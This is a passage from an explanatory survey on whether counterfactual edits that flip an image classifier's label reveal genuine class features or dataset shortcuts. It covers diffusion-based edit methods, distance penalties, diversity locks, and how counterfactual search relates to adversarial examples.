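# Do counterfactual edits that flip a classifier's label show real class features or dataset shortcuts?

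## What a counterfactual edit is and what a label flip leaves open

A counterfactual edit is a small, realistic change to an image or video, meant to make a classifier assign it a different, chosen label, called the target class. Researchers make such edits to find out what a classifier responds to. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a face "not smiling". If lifting the corners of the mouth flips the label to "smiling", the mouth presumably matters to the classifier's decision. But changes that have nothing to do with smiling can also flip the label.

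A classifier here is a neural network that takes an image and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list. That probability is the classifier's confidence in the label, and the label with the highest confidence is its prediction. Developers train the network by running it on labelled photographs and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until its predictions match the labels. Any cue that tends to appear with a label in those photographs helps the network match that label, even if the cue has nothing to do with what the label means.

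Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe two well-known cases: a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and one that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on the usual benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. When discussing a single edit, it is easier to use "shortcut" for the cue itself, meaning something that predicts the label in the training data without making an input belong to the class. Papers also call this a spurious feature, a confounder or a Clever Hans feature, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. A class feature is a property that does make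 an input belong to the class, such as the shape of a smiling mouth.

### From loan refusals to photographs

Counterfactual explanations entered machine learning through a legal debate about whether European data-protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explanations that don't require understanding how the algorithm works internally. In its example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The explanation describes the most similar situation in which the decision would be different, which philosophers call the closest possible world. Martens and Provost had earlier developed a related method, which removed words from documents until a classifier stopped labelling a website "adult".

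Finding the nearest alternative is a search. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the example. For an original input $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wanted output $y'$, they look for the input $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

The squared term shrinks as the classifier's output approaches $y'$, and the distance $d$ grows as $x'$ moves away from the original. The search raises the weight $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$.

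They tried this on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance-exam score and race, with race coded as 0 or 1. Searching for the nearest input with an average predicted grade produced impossible race values, such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced the value to be 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

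Photographs make impossible inputs much easier to hit. An image consists of tens of thousands of pixel values or more, and the nearest image with another label often differs from the original only by a pattern too faint to see (an adversarial edit). Wachter and colleagues therefore held that it matters at least as much for the result to come from a possible world as for it to be close. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, give the usual formulation for images, which has that requirement built in:

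$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x')<0 \;\text{ and }\; x'\in\mathcal{M}$$

A positive value of $f$ stands for the original label and a negative value for the other one. The data manifold $\mathcal{M}$ is roughly the set of images that could pass as real ones of the same kind. The goal is to find the nearest realistic input that the classifier labels differently.

The formula does not refer to what the labels mean. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) review 39 papers with methods for generating counterfactuals. They call a counterfactual "valid" if the classifier puts it in the desired class. The flip rate, the share of attempts that change the label to the target class, uses the same criterion for success.

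No one can write down the set $\mathcal{M}$, so a generator stands in for it, now usually a diffusion model. To train one, developers mix each real image $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions, $x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where a smaller $\bar\alpha_t$ means more noise, and a network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. Removing the predicted noise a little at a time can then turn pure noise into a new image that resembles the training images. A common recipe for a counterfactual edit adds just enough noise to the original photograph to destroy its details but keep its coarse layout, then denoises it, using the classifier to guide each step towards the target class. Denoising also removes much of the faint noise that could fool the classifier, but keeps a visible change such as a different mouth. In *Back to the Feature*, Wang, Che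 and colleagues (2025) attribute the popularity of diffusion models to stable training and image quality. They use a video diffusion model that continues from the first frame of the original clip, and they adjust the initial noise until the classifier gives the result the new label.

Realism does not favour class features, though. A bolder watermark is as realistic as a smile.

### The smile and the watermark

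Delzer and Bender built a dataset with both a real class feature and a shortcut. They took faces from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, and added a watermark to the lower right corner of every image, with an opacity between invisible and solid. In one version of their training set, 98% of the smiling faces have a bold watermark and 98% of the others have a faint one, so a network can predict the label from either the mouth or the watermark.

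The trained network classified 94% of the validation images correctly, but those images contain the same correlation. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of face and watermark, accuracy fell to 51.3% overall and 7.3% in the worst group. A classifier that used only the watermark would score about 98% on such validation images and 50% on the balanced test, so the network had evidently learned something close to that rule.

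Delzer and Bender illustrate such a setting with two edits that change the classifier's label from "not smiling" to "smiling". The first changes the mouth area so that the person smiles. They call this a true counterfactual, because the edited input really belongs to the target class. The second leaves the mouth as it was and makes the watermark more opaque. They call this a false counterfactual, because the label flips although the input still belongs to its original class.

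The classifier cannot determine which of these has happened, because its own label is in doubt. That requires an oracle, which is a person who looks at the face or, in large experiments, a second model whose training data did not contain the shortcut. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, define the test slightly differently and call a counterfactual true if it changed the causal feature. The two tests usually agree, but they differ when an edit lifts the mouth enough to flip the classifier's label but not enough for a viewer to see a smile. An oracle that judges by class would label this edit false because the person still isn't smiling, even though the edit changed the class feature and involved no shortcut.

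### Reliance and membership

Two questions are easy to run together at this point. The question of reliance is whether the edit shows what the classifier uses to reach its label. The question of membership is whether the thing it uses belongs to the class. An oracle looks at the edited picture and compares it with the meaning of the label, and this leaves reliance largely untouched. The smile example gives four cases:

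| What the edit changed | What a viewer sees | Oracle's verdict | What the flip indicates about the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class feature only | A smile, same watermark | True | It responds to the mouth, strongly or weakly |
| Shortcut only | Same mouth, bolder watermark | False | It responds to the watermark |
| Neither | No recognisable difference | False | It has a weak spot near this image |
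| Both at once | A smile and a bolder watermark | True | It responds to one of them or to the combination |

An adversarial edit also gets a verdict of "false", so someone still has to look at what changed before treating that verdict as evidence of a shortcut.

Edits that change both cues are hard to interpret, and shortcuts make them likely. In the watermark data, most smiling faces have a bold watermark and most other faces have a faint one. Bender and colleagues point out that some methods turn images from one of these majority groups into images from the other, changing both the smile and the watermark. The edited picture then looks like a typical member of the target class. It passes the oracle check, and a viewer looking at the mouth may not notice that the watermark in the corner has changed too.

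Hair colour is a less artificial example. Blond men are rare in CelebA, so a classifier for blond hair can pick up on the person's sex instead. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, describe methods that push an image straight across the classifier's decision boundary and alter hair, make-up and apparent gender together. They also tried changing one attribute at a time, on a classifier whose training data linked hair colour to sex in 98% of cases. The edits almost always came out as intended, but whether the label flipped was close to chance. The classifier used both cues, and the unedited one still counted towards the old label. A mixed edit is therefore not necessarily a generator error, because changing one cue is sometimes not enough to flip the label.

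A "true" verdict does not rule out that the classifier also uses a shortcut, even when the edit changed only the class feature. Wachter and colleagues noticed in their law-school data that a counterfactual that changes a student's race is evidence that the prediction depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. This is because a counterfactual shows only some of the dependencies behind a decision. Similarly, if an edit flips the label by changing the smile, the classifier may still use the watermark too.

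### What "faithful" means

An explanation that correctly identifies what a model relies on is usually called "faithful". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. They study explanations that mark the important parts of an input, and prove that two measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency keeps only the marked parts and checks whether the prediction holds, while comprehensiveness deletes the marked parts and checks whether the prediction weakens. For example, if a smile and a watermark are each enough for the prediction, an explanation that marks only the watermark does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues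 suggest that a similar analysis may extend to counterfactual explanations.

The word "faithful" covers an even wider range of meanings when applied to counterfactuals. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it correctly reports what happened when the model ran, for instance that a proposed counterfactual changed the decision as required. By that standard, a correct report of any flip is faithful, even if the edit was adversarial.

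Wang and colleagues use "faithful" in another sense, to mean that the target classifier alone guides the search for their video edits. They criticise earlier methods for using other guidance. One also follows the signals of a second, more robust classifier, and another puts the name of the target class into the prompt of a text-to-image model. An edit made that way may show what the other model associates with the class. The criticism is fair, but guidance from the target classifier alone does not guarantee a faithful result. Their own clips still pass through a video generator that they fine-tuned on footage from the classifier's domain. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that, with generators in general, the result may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator treats as a normal image, or artefacts of the search, and that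 these can be hard to tell apart.

The strictest definition, from Bender, Kunz and colleagues, sets three conditions. The edited image must be realistic. Realistic images very close to it must also get the target label, so that the flip doesn't depend on a single point. The change must also run in the direction to which the decision is locally most sensitive, written as $|\cos(x-x',w)|\approx 1$, where $w$ is the dominant direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. Nobody can check these conditions directly on real photographs, and their experiments use proxies. But the definition is useful for finding shortcuts because it counts an edit as faithful only if it changes what the classifier generally relies on, whether that is a class feature or a shortcut.

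None of these definitions requires the edited feature to belong to the class. An edit to a feature that doesn't belong to the class can therefore be a faithful explanation of a biased classifier. Wachter and colleagues write that counterfactuals in general describe a decision-maker's beliefs, which "need not reflect reality". For example, if a man trusts a woman more because she is a Capricorn, it is correct to say that he would trust her less if she were not, even though his belief about Capricorns is unfounded.

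For the network that scored 51.3% on balanced faces, the edit that makes the watermark bolder is the faithful one. An edit that flipped the same network's label by adding a smile would be a true counterfactual, but it would mislead by suggesting that the network had learned to recognise smiles. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues accept lower image quality as a consequence, since a poor picture that reveals the feature in use is arguably more useful than a good one that does not. False counterfactuals are also useful in practice because developers can add them to the training data under their original label.

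## How the search for a flip decides which feature to change

A counterfactual edit is the result of a search for a small change that flips the label. The search formula doesn't include what the labels mean, so the search changes either the smile or the watermark, depending on which can flip the label with a smaller edit.

### The loss and its gradient

The formula that Wachter and colleagues applied to their law-school data carries over to images almost unchanged. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, write it as a loss, a number that the search tries to make small:

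$$\mathcal{L}(x')=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}\bigl(f(x'),y'\bigr)+D(x',x)$$

The first term replaces the squared difference and is usually the negative logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the target class $y'$. The second is still the distance from the original. At each step, a program computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter, and adjusts the pixels in the opposite direction. The first term contributes the largest changes to the pixels that most affect the classifier's output, while the second moves every changed pixel back towards its original value.

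On raw pixels, this procedure tends to produce an adversarial edit. Image methods therefore pass the gradient through the generator. If the generator turns an input $z$ into an image $G(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_z\mathcal{L}=J_G(z)^{\top}\,\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$$

where $J_G$ describes how each output pixel responds to each entry of $z$. Pixel patterns that the generator cannot produce mostly drop out of this product. What remains are changes that the generator can draw and that also move the classifier's output. A smile and a watermark both qualify if the generator learned from images that contained them.

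### Adding noise once or in every round

Diffusion models complicate this because they work on noisy images, while an ordinary classifier is trained only on clean ones. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) addresses this with a method called DiME. It adds noise to the photograph once, up to step 60 of a 200-step schedule, and then removes it step by step. Before each step, DiME runs a separate, full denoising to get a clean preview $x_t$ of the noisy image $z_t$, and computes the gradient of the loss on that preview.

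Carrying this gradient back through all the denoising steps would take too much memory. DiME instead goes back to the formula for mixing an image with noise, treats the noise as fixed and divides the gradient by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, the weight of the clean image in the mixture. It then draws the next, slightly cleaner image from

$$z_{t-1}\sim\mathcal{N}\Bigl(\mu(z_t)-\Sigma(z_t)\,\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\nabla_{x_t}\mathcal{L},\;\Sigma(z_t)\Bigr)$$

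Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and variance that the diffusion model would use without guidance. The gradient shifts the mean a little towards the target class. Because of the previews, one edit takes about 1,800 runs of the diffusion network. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) replaces each preview with a one-step estimate of the clean image, which makes its version, FastDiME, about 20 times faster.

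*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) presents DVCE, a method that also adds noise once but starts halfway through the schedule. DVCE rescales the classifier's gradient and the distance gradient to length one, then combines them with fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.15. This keeps the balance between flipping the label and staying close to the original roughly constant across images. For ordinary classifiers the changes were still barely visible, so DVCE also uses the second, more robust classifier mentioned earlier.

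Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, take a different route with a method called ACE. It edits the photograph's own pixels and repeats the noising and denoising in every round. In each round, ACE adds a little noise (5 steps out of 50), denoises the result, classifies it and carries the gradient back through those few steps to the pixels. The changed photograph is the input to the next round. Writing $F$ for one pass of noising and denoising, the search minimises

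$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}\bigl(F(x');y'\bigr)+\lambda_d\,d(x',x)$$

A standard adversarial attack computes the pixel updates. The filter $F$ is meant to stop the attack from producing an adversarial edit, since a faint pattern that $F$ removes doesn't reach the classifier and so can't lower the loss.

| | DiME | DVCE | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it adds noise | Once, at the start | Once, at the start | Lightly, in every round |
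| What the classifier receives | A fully denoised preview | A one-step estimate of the clean image | The current image after noising and denoising |
| Distance term | Perceptual similarity and a small L1 term | L1 | L1 or L2 |
| When it ends | After the last denoising step, with a retry if the label has not flipped | After the last denoising step | After 50 rounds, followed by repainting |

The amount of noise affects which features can change. DiME adds enough noise to destroy fine detail everywhere, and the generator then redraws it. This makes large changes possible, but details unrelated to the label, such as the shape of a pendant, may change too. ACE adds less noise and preserves more of the original, so a large change has to build up over many rounds.

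### What the distance penalty selects

The L1 distance in the table is the sum of the absolute changes to the features, while the L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A classifier with two features is enough to show the difference.

Suppose the class feature $c$ is how far the corners of the mouth are raised, and the shortcut $s$ is how bold the watermark is. Both range from −1 to 1. The classifier computes the score $2c+6s$ and predicts "smiling" when the score is above zero. Its confidence in that label is $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. An unsmiling face with a faint watermark has $c=s=-1$ and a score of −8, so the edit must raise the score by 8 to reach the boundary.

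| Edit | $c$ | $s$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −8 |
| Smallest L2 change | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Smallest L1 change | −1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Watermark at maximum | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Smile at maximum | 1 | −1 | −4 |

The smallest L2 change moves both features in proportion to their weights, $c$ by 0.4 and $s$ by 1.2, because squaring penalizes one large change more than two moderate ones. Under L1, every unit of change counts the same. A unit of $s$ raises the score by 6 points and a unit of $c$ by only 2, so the smallest edit moves $s$ by 1.33 and leaves $c$ alone. Raising the watermark all the way gives a score of 4 and a confidence of 98.2%, with the mouth unchanged. A full smile without the watermark doesn't flip the label.

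Either minimal edit, pushed just past the boundary, is a false counterfactual, because the mouth is still well on the unsmiling side. The L1 edit changes only the watermark, but the L2 edit also moves the mouth slightly, and a viewer could mistake that movement for the reason the label flipped.

Wachter and colleagues saw the same dependence on the distance in their law-school data. One student had a grade average of 3.1, an entrance-exam score of 39 and a predicted first-year result slightly above average. They asked what would make the prediction exactly average, keeping race at an allowed value. With plain squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. Grades span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a drastic change in grades counted as small. When they divided each squared change by the feature's standard deviation, the answer for the same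 student and network was 3.0 and 34, so the main change was now in the exam score instead of the grades.

They recommend an L1 distance that divides each change by how much the feature typically varies:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

$\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, the median distance of its values from their median. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, notes as advantages that the counterfactuals usually change few features and are unaffected by the units used for each feature.

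Image methods generally apply L1 or L2 to pixels or to a compressed version of the image, so they don't count how many meaningful features change. In ACE, the L1 version made the most local edits and the L2 version made broader ones. Which works better depends on the label, since a smile occupies a small part of the face and age shows all over it. An L1 search may fail to flip the label when the target class differs from the original in many places. When ACE tried to turn sorrel horses into zebras or zebras into sorrel horses, it flipped 47% of the images with L1 and 81% with L2.

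### When the search stops

An edit that stops at the boundary has a confidence of 50%, and most methods go further. DiME always completes the denoising. If the label has not flipped by then, it starts again with a larger weight on the classification term (first 8, then 10, then 15). Jeanneret and colleagues tried a version of DiME that stops guiding the image as soon as the preview flips the label. It succeeded about as often, but the classifier's average confidence in the successful edits was 65%, compared with 92% for the full procedure.

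Requiring higher confidence can make the search change another feature. In the example, changing the watermark alone can raise confidence to at most 98.2%. To reach 99%, the search must also change the mouth, raising $c$ by 0.3. The finished edit then shows a bolder watermark and a slightly lifted mouth, although the watermark change alone was enough to flip the label.

### Restoring the rest of the image

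A distance penalty discourages unnecessary changes but doesn't prevent them. When ACE targets a smile, the denoising may also alter the hair. ACE therefore adds a repainting step, based on an image-completion technique called RePaint. It compares the edited image with the original, widens the areas that differ and applies a threshold, which gives a mask $m$ with 1 where changes may stay and 0 elsewhere. It then adds noise to the edited image and denoises it again, and before each denoising step it pastes in the original outside the mask:

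$$x_t' = m\cdot x_t+(1-m)\cdot x_t^{\text{orig}}$$

Here $x_t^{\text{orig}}$ is the original photograph with the same amount of noise added. The final image is identical to the original outside the mask.

Jeanneret and colleagues justify restoring the hair by saying that it is presumably uncorrelated with smiling. The mask selects changes by the size of the pixel difference, so it doesn't test that assumption. It would keep a bold watermark, but a slight colour cast over the whole picture could fall below the threshold and be removed, even if the classifier relied on it.

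Weng and colleagues also point out that the classifier does not guide the repainting, so restoring the original pixels could flip the label back. This hardly happened in ACE's tests on smiles, where the flip rate was above 99.8% both before and after repainting. Still, FastDiME applies its mask during the search, as does the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) from Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, so that the classifier's guidance can make up for what the mask removes.

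Some newer methods restrict the search more tightly. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, recompute a mask at every step from the classifier's gradient. The mask admits the pixels with the largest gradient (5% of pixels for smiles, 10% for age), plus a small margin. This concentrates the edit where the classifier is most sensitive, but a cue that needs a weak change over half the image has little chance of appearing. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) describes a method that fixes a small editable region in advance and removes the parts of the gradient that relate to the background, treating them as adversarial. If the classifier relies on the background, this search cannot reveal it.

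### A changed shortcut may not be the main cue

The search doesn't always change the feature with the larger weight, although it did in the example with $2c+6s$. Suppose the score is $6c+4s$, so the class feature has the larger weight. The image starts at $c=-0.2$ and $s=-1$, with a score of −5.2. Changing $c$ by one unit adds 6 to the search's penalty, because the feature covers many pixels, and changing $s$ by one unit adds 1.

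Moving only the shortcut requires a change of $5.2/4=1.3$ units, with a penalty of 1.3. Moving only the class feature requires a smaller change of $5.2/6\approx0.87$ units, but the penalty is 5.2, so the lowest-penalty edit again changes the shortcut. With an L1 penalty and a score that is a weighted sum of the features, the lowest-penalty edit starts with the feature that has the largest ratio of weight to penalty per unit. That ratio is 4 for the shortcut and 1 for the class feature. An edited shortcut therefore shows that the classifier responds to the shortcut, but not that the shortcut matters most.

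Penalising large edits can also hide a shortcut. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called Square, in which the correct label depends on the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the large background usually matches it. The classifier learned to use the background. Because the background has far more pixels, a search that penalises pixel changes might brighten only the square, making the classifier appear to rely on the correct feature. The dataset was meant to expose this bias, and the older methods did often change the square. The penalty is only part of the explanation, however, because SCE changed the background only about a quarter as often once its L1 penalty and repainting were removed. On a real network, the outcome also depends on where the search gets stuck, which the two-feature arithmetic leaves out.

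A follow-up test can confirm that the classifier responds to a suspected cue. ACE's edits towards "smiling" often raised the cheekbones and reddened the cheeks. Jeanneret and colleagues then photographed a person with high cheekbones who was not smiling, and the classifier labelled the photograph "smiling". Red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence. However, the test doesn't compare the influence of the cheekbones with that of the mouth.

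### Looking for a second route

The search usually returns the first adequate edit it finds. In the $6c+4s$ example, this edit changes only the watermark, so it doesn't show the larger weight on the mouth. Wachter and colleagues suggest producing several counterfactuals for each case. They start the search from different random values and keep the distinct solutions. DiME similarly gets variety from the random noise in the diffusion process.

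Random restarts help only if the search can reach more than one solution. With an L1 penalty, each of the two small examples has a single best solution, so every successful restart changes the watermark. Restarts can also produce variety unrelated to the classifier. Jeanneret and colleagues found that DiME's edits varied more than ACE's, but attributed this partly to changes in regions that should have stayed the same, such as the background.

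A more direct approach is to forbid the route already found. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues credit Russell with doing this for tabular data, by preventing the same feature from changing in two counterfactuals. SCE extends the idea to images with what they call a lock-based diversifier. For each new edit, it goes back to the original photograph and repeats these steps:

1. Add noise to the current image, denoise it and take a gradient step towards the target class, using a smoothed copy of the classifier.
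2. Remove the part of the change that follows the same direction as an earlier edit, and restore the regions that the earlier edit altered.
3. Repaint everything else that doesn't need to change.
4. Check the original classifier, and stop once its output passes a set threshold.

In the $6c+4s$ example, the first search raises the watermark by 1.3. The second has to leave the watermark at −1, so it raises the mouth by 0.87, and the label flips again. The two edits show that changing either feature alone can flip the label. The mouth had to move across 43% of its range and the watermark across 65%. By this rough comparison, the classifier is more sensitive to the mouth, although the first edit didn't change it.

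On real faces, SCE found two ways to flip the label "blond". One changed the hair colour, and the other changed features associated with being male or female, which exposed a shortcut. When Bender and colleagues replaced the lock with random restarts on the Square data, the diversity score fell from 95.5 to 7.4. This score compares the directions in which two edits of the same image change its known features, so irrelevant pixel differences barely affect it.

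*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) uses a simpler lock, adding up the pixel differences from all earlier edits and freezing every region where the total exceeds a threshold. It works at resolutions up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and identified blue eyes as a cue used by a blond-hair classifier. FastDiME missed this cue at low resolution, where the eyes have too little detail.

Locking by region can fail when two features occupy the same pixels. Apparent gender affects much of the face, so freezing the whole region that one edit changed may also block edits to a different feature there. Bender, Kunz and colleagues make this criticism of SCE and propose editing along separate concepts instead. Their method, DiDAE, represents an image as a combination of learned directions, ideally one per concept. It moves one direction at a time to the lowest or highest value found in a validation set, without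 searching for the smallest change. In the $6c+4s$ example, raising either feature to 1 flips the label, with scores of 2 for the mouth and 2.8 for the watermark. DiDAE therefore finds both ways to flip the label, however many pixels each one changes, provided the learned directions separate the concepts.

A second search sometimes finds nothing. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues obtained only one or two distinct edits per image. There may be no other way to flip the classifier to the target class, but the generator may also be unable to draw the relevant feature, or the search may have stalled. Even when no second edit can flip the label, the remaining features may still affect the score. With the score $2c+6s$ and the watermark locked at −1, no smile can flip the label, yet the mouth still has a weight of 2.

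## Why a confident flip does not show that an edit is faithful

Papers often print the classifier's confidence beside a finished edit, but a high figure such as 98% shows only that the search succeeded. Each step of the search is meant to raise that confidence, so a successful search ends with high confidence whatever it changed. The figure therefore can't serve as an independent check on whether the edit changed something the classifier really uses.

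An edit can flip a classifier's label with high confidence while changing the image very little. Suppose an image has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the classifier's score is a weighted sum of these values, with every weight either 0.02 or −0.02, and that the original image scores −5, which gives 0.7% confidence in the target class. Raising each value with a positive weight by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, and lowering each value with a negative weight by the same amount would barely change the score individually. Together, these shifts add 11.8 to the score and raise confidence to 99.9%. Random shifts of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.03, because they mostly cancel out.

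Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that such images exist because these tiny effects add up. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, lists this explanation with three rivals. Szegedy and colleagues argue that the images lie in improbable regions that neither training nor test data reach. Tanay and Griffin attribute them to a tilted decision boundary that runs close to the real data. Ilyas and colleagues hold that faint patterns in the training images really predict the labels, and that classifiers learn these patterns although people don't use them. If they are right, even an adversarial edit can be faithful, because it may change a pattern that the classifier generally relies on but that nobody can see or name.

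### One search under two names

Security researchers were searching for the nearest input that gets a chosen other label before anyone used this search for explanations. They call the results adversarial examples. The problem is the same as finding a counterfactual, except that the result doesn't have to be realistic. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but they saw two differences. Attacks use distances that favour small changes to many pixels, and the altered images don't come from a possible world.

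Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both distinctions. Su and colleagues had made a classifier mislabel most images by changing a single pixel in each. Such a change is visible and as sparse as an explanation could be, yet it explains nothing. Adversarial images aren't impossible either, since researchers have printed them, photographed the prints with poor cameras and fooled the classifier again. Browne and Swift conclude that the two procedures are formally equivalent and differ only in semantics, because a loan applicant understands a change in income but nobody can interpret a change in the redness of one pixel. They would accept a counterfactual for an image if it referred to parts of the network with a known meaning. Their invented example is a unit that responds to hubcaps, whose activation would have to rise from 0.32 to 0.87 for the label to become "car".

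On this view, the result depends on which coordinates the search changes. A generator's inputs are better coordinates than pixels, but none of them is labeled "smile", so a viewer has to interpret the change by looking at the finished image.

Freiesleben thinks "equivalent" goes too far. If a classifier always gave the right label, a search starting from a handwritten 3 would still find a nearby image with another label, perhaps a 9 that looks much like the 3, but that image would really be a 9. This classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same thing. Freiesleben therefore defines adversarial examples as misclassified, while counterfactuals may or may not be.

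The second difference in Freiesleben's account is that a counterfactual has to be the closest input with the other label, whereas an attack only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. A more distant input may include changes that had no effect on the label. For example, a rejected loan applicant might be shown an input where both her salary and her gender differ. She would think her gender was a reason for the refusal, even if changing it made no difference to the model.

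Under Freiesleben's misclassification criterion, a bolder watermark that flips an unsmiling face to "smiling" counts as adversarial because the new label is wrong, even though it is also the edit that best explains the network. The criterion separates true counterfactuals from false ones, but not a visible shortcut from invisible noise. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) departs from Freiesleben here and uses an older description of an attack as an "imperceptible non-random perturbation". By that standard, the watermark edit isn't an attack, but the one-step pixel shift is.

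Choosing the closest image with another label also causes problems with photographs, because that image is usually an adversarial example. Freiesleben explains that possible images vastly outnumber training images, training images from different classes lie far apart, and there are only a few labels. The nearest point with another label is therefore probably in a region with no training examples, where the classifier's labels are unreliable. Freiesleben leaves it as an empirical question whether a better distance measure would yield fewer adversarial examples. Bender and colleagues would rather give up strict closeness. For a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious", they prefer a decisive change to the mouth over a combination of faint changes to unrelated pixels that has the same effect.

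Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out conditions under which an explanation method and an attack return the same answer. One of their pairs consists of Wachter and colleagues' search and DeepFool, an attack that steps repeatedly towards the decision boundary. They assume that the score is linear near the input, $f(x)=w^\top x+b$, and use the L2 distance. Both methods then move the input along $w$. With the search's penalty set so that it exactly reaches a target score $t$, the change is

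$$\delta=\frac{t-f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

and DeepFool's step is the same with $t=0$. For the smile-and-watermark score $2c+6s$, DeepFool would raise the mouth by 0.4 and the watermark by 1.2, exactly the smallest L2 change found by the counterfactual search. Another well-known attack, by Carlini and Wagner, also coincides with the search for one setting of its constant. The result extends to methods that search through a generator. One such explanation method and one such attack have identical objectives if they share the generator and the network that encodes inputs for it, and if both may change every feature.

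Pawelczyk and colleagues then ran the methods on tables of income and bail data, ranked the features by how much each method changed them, and compared the rankings. On neural networks, the rank correlation between an explanation method and an attack was 0.92 to 1.00 when both searched the raw features or both searched through a generator. It fell to between 0.63 and 0.74 when one searched the raw features and the other used a generator. The rankings therefore depended more on whether a method used a generator than on whether it was meant to explain or to attack. The size of the overlap may differ for image classifiers, because the tests used no images and real image classifiers are linear only over short distances. The algebra still applies wherever the linear approximation holds.

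### Realistic images with the wrong label

Image methods use a generator because it can't draw most patterns like the one-step pixel shift. But the attack in Pawelczyk and colleagues' last pair also uses a generator, and it still searches for the classifier's mistakes. Bender and colleagues point out that a classifier's output has local irregularities even among realistic images, and that a search for the smallest realistic change may exploit one of them.

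An invented example shows how this can happen. Let $c$ be how far the mouth is raised and $u$ some realistic but irrelevant property, such as the fall of light on a cheek. The classifier computes the score

$$2c+0.6\sin(20u)-0.5$$

At $c=u=0$ the score is −0.5. A small change in the light $u$ changes the score six times as much as the same change in the mouth $c$, so the search changes the light and flips the label at $u=0.05$. Changing only the mouth would have required $c=0.25$. Yet the light has little overall effect on the classifier's score, because it can never add more than 0.6, and by $u=0.16$ the label has flipped back.

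Requiring high confidence would rule out this edit, since the light alone can't raise confidence above about 52%. But a photograph has many such properties. Twenty changes of this size could together add 12 points and raise confidence above 99.9% in an image that looks entirely natural.

According to Bender and colleagues, DiME, ACE and FastDiME have no safeguard against such quirks. Their own method, SCE, uses the smoothed copy of the classifier as its safeguard. They train the copy to match the original's outputs on images altered by an attack and on blends of two images, so that it keeps the broad trends but loses the small fluctuations. The edit is then more likely to show a general dependence, but its direction now comes from the copy. Freiesleben calls it controversial to use such substitute models for explanations, because an explanation has to be faithful to the model, while an attack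 only has to work.

### What adversarial training changes

Developers can also make the classifier itself less sensitive to small patterns. Adversarial training replaces each training image with the worst version of it that an attack can find within a budget $\epsilon$, and then adjusts the weights so that the classifier still gives the right label:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\bigl(f_w(x+\delta),y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

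The usual attack for the inner step is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and shrinks the total change whenever it exceeds the budget.

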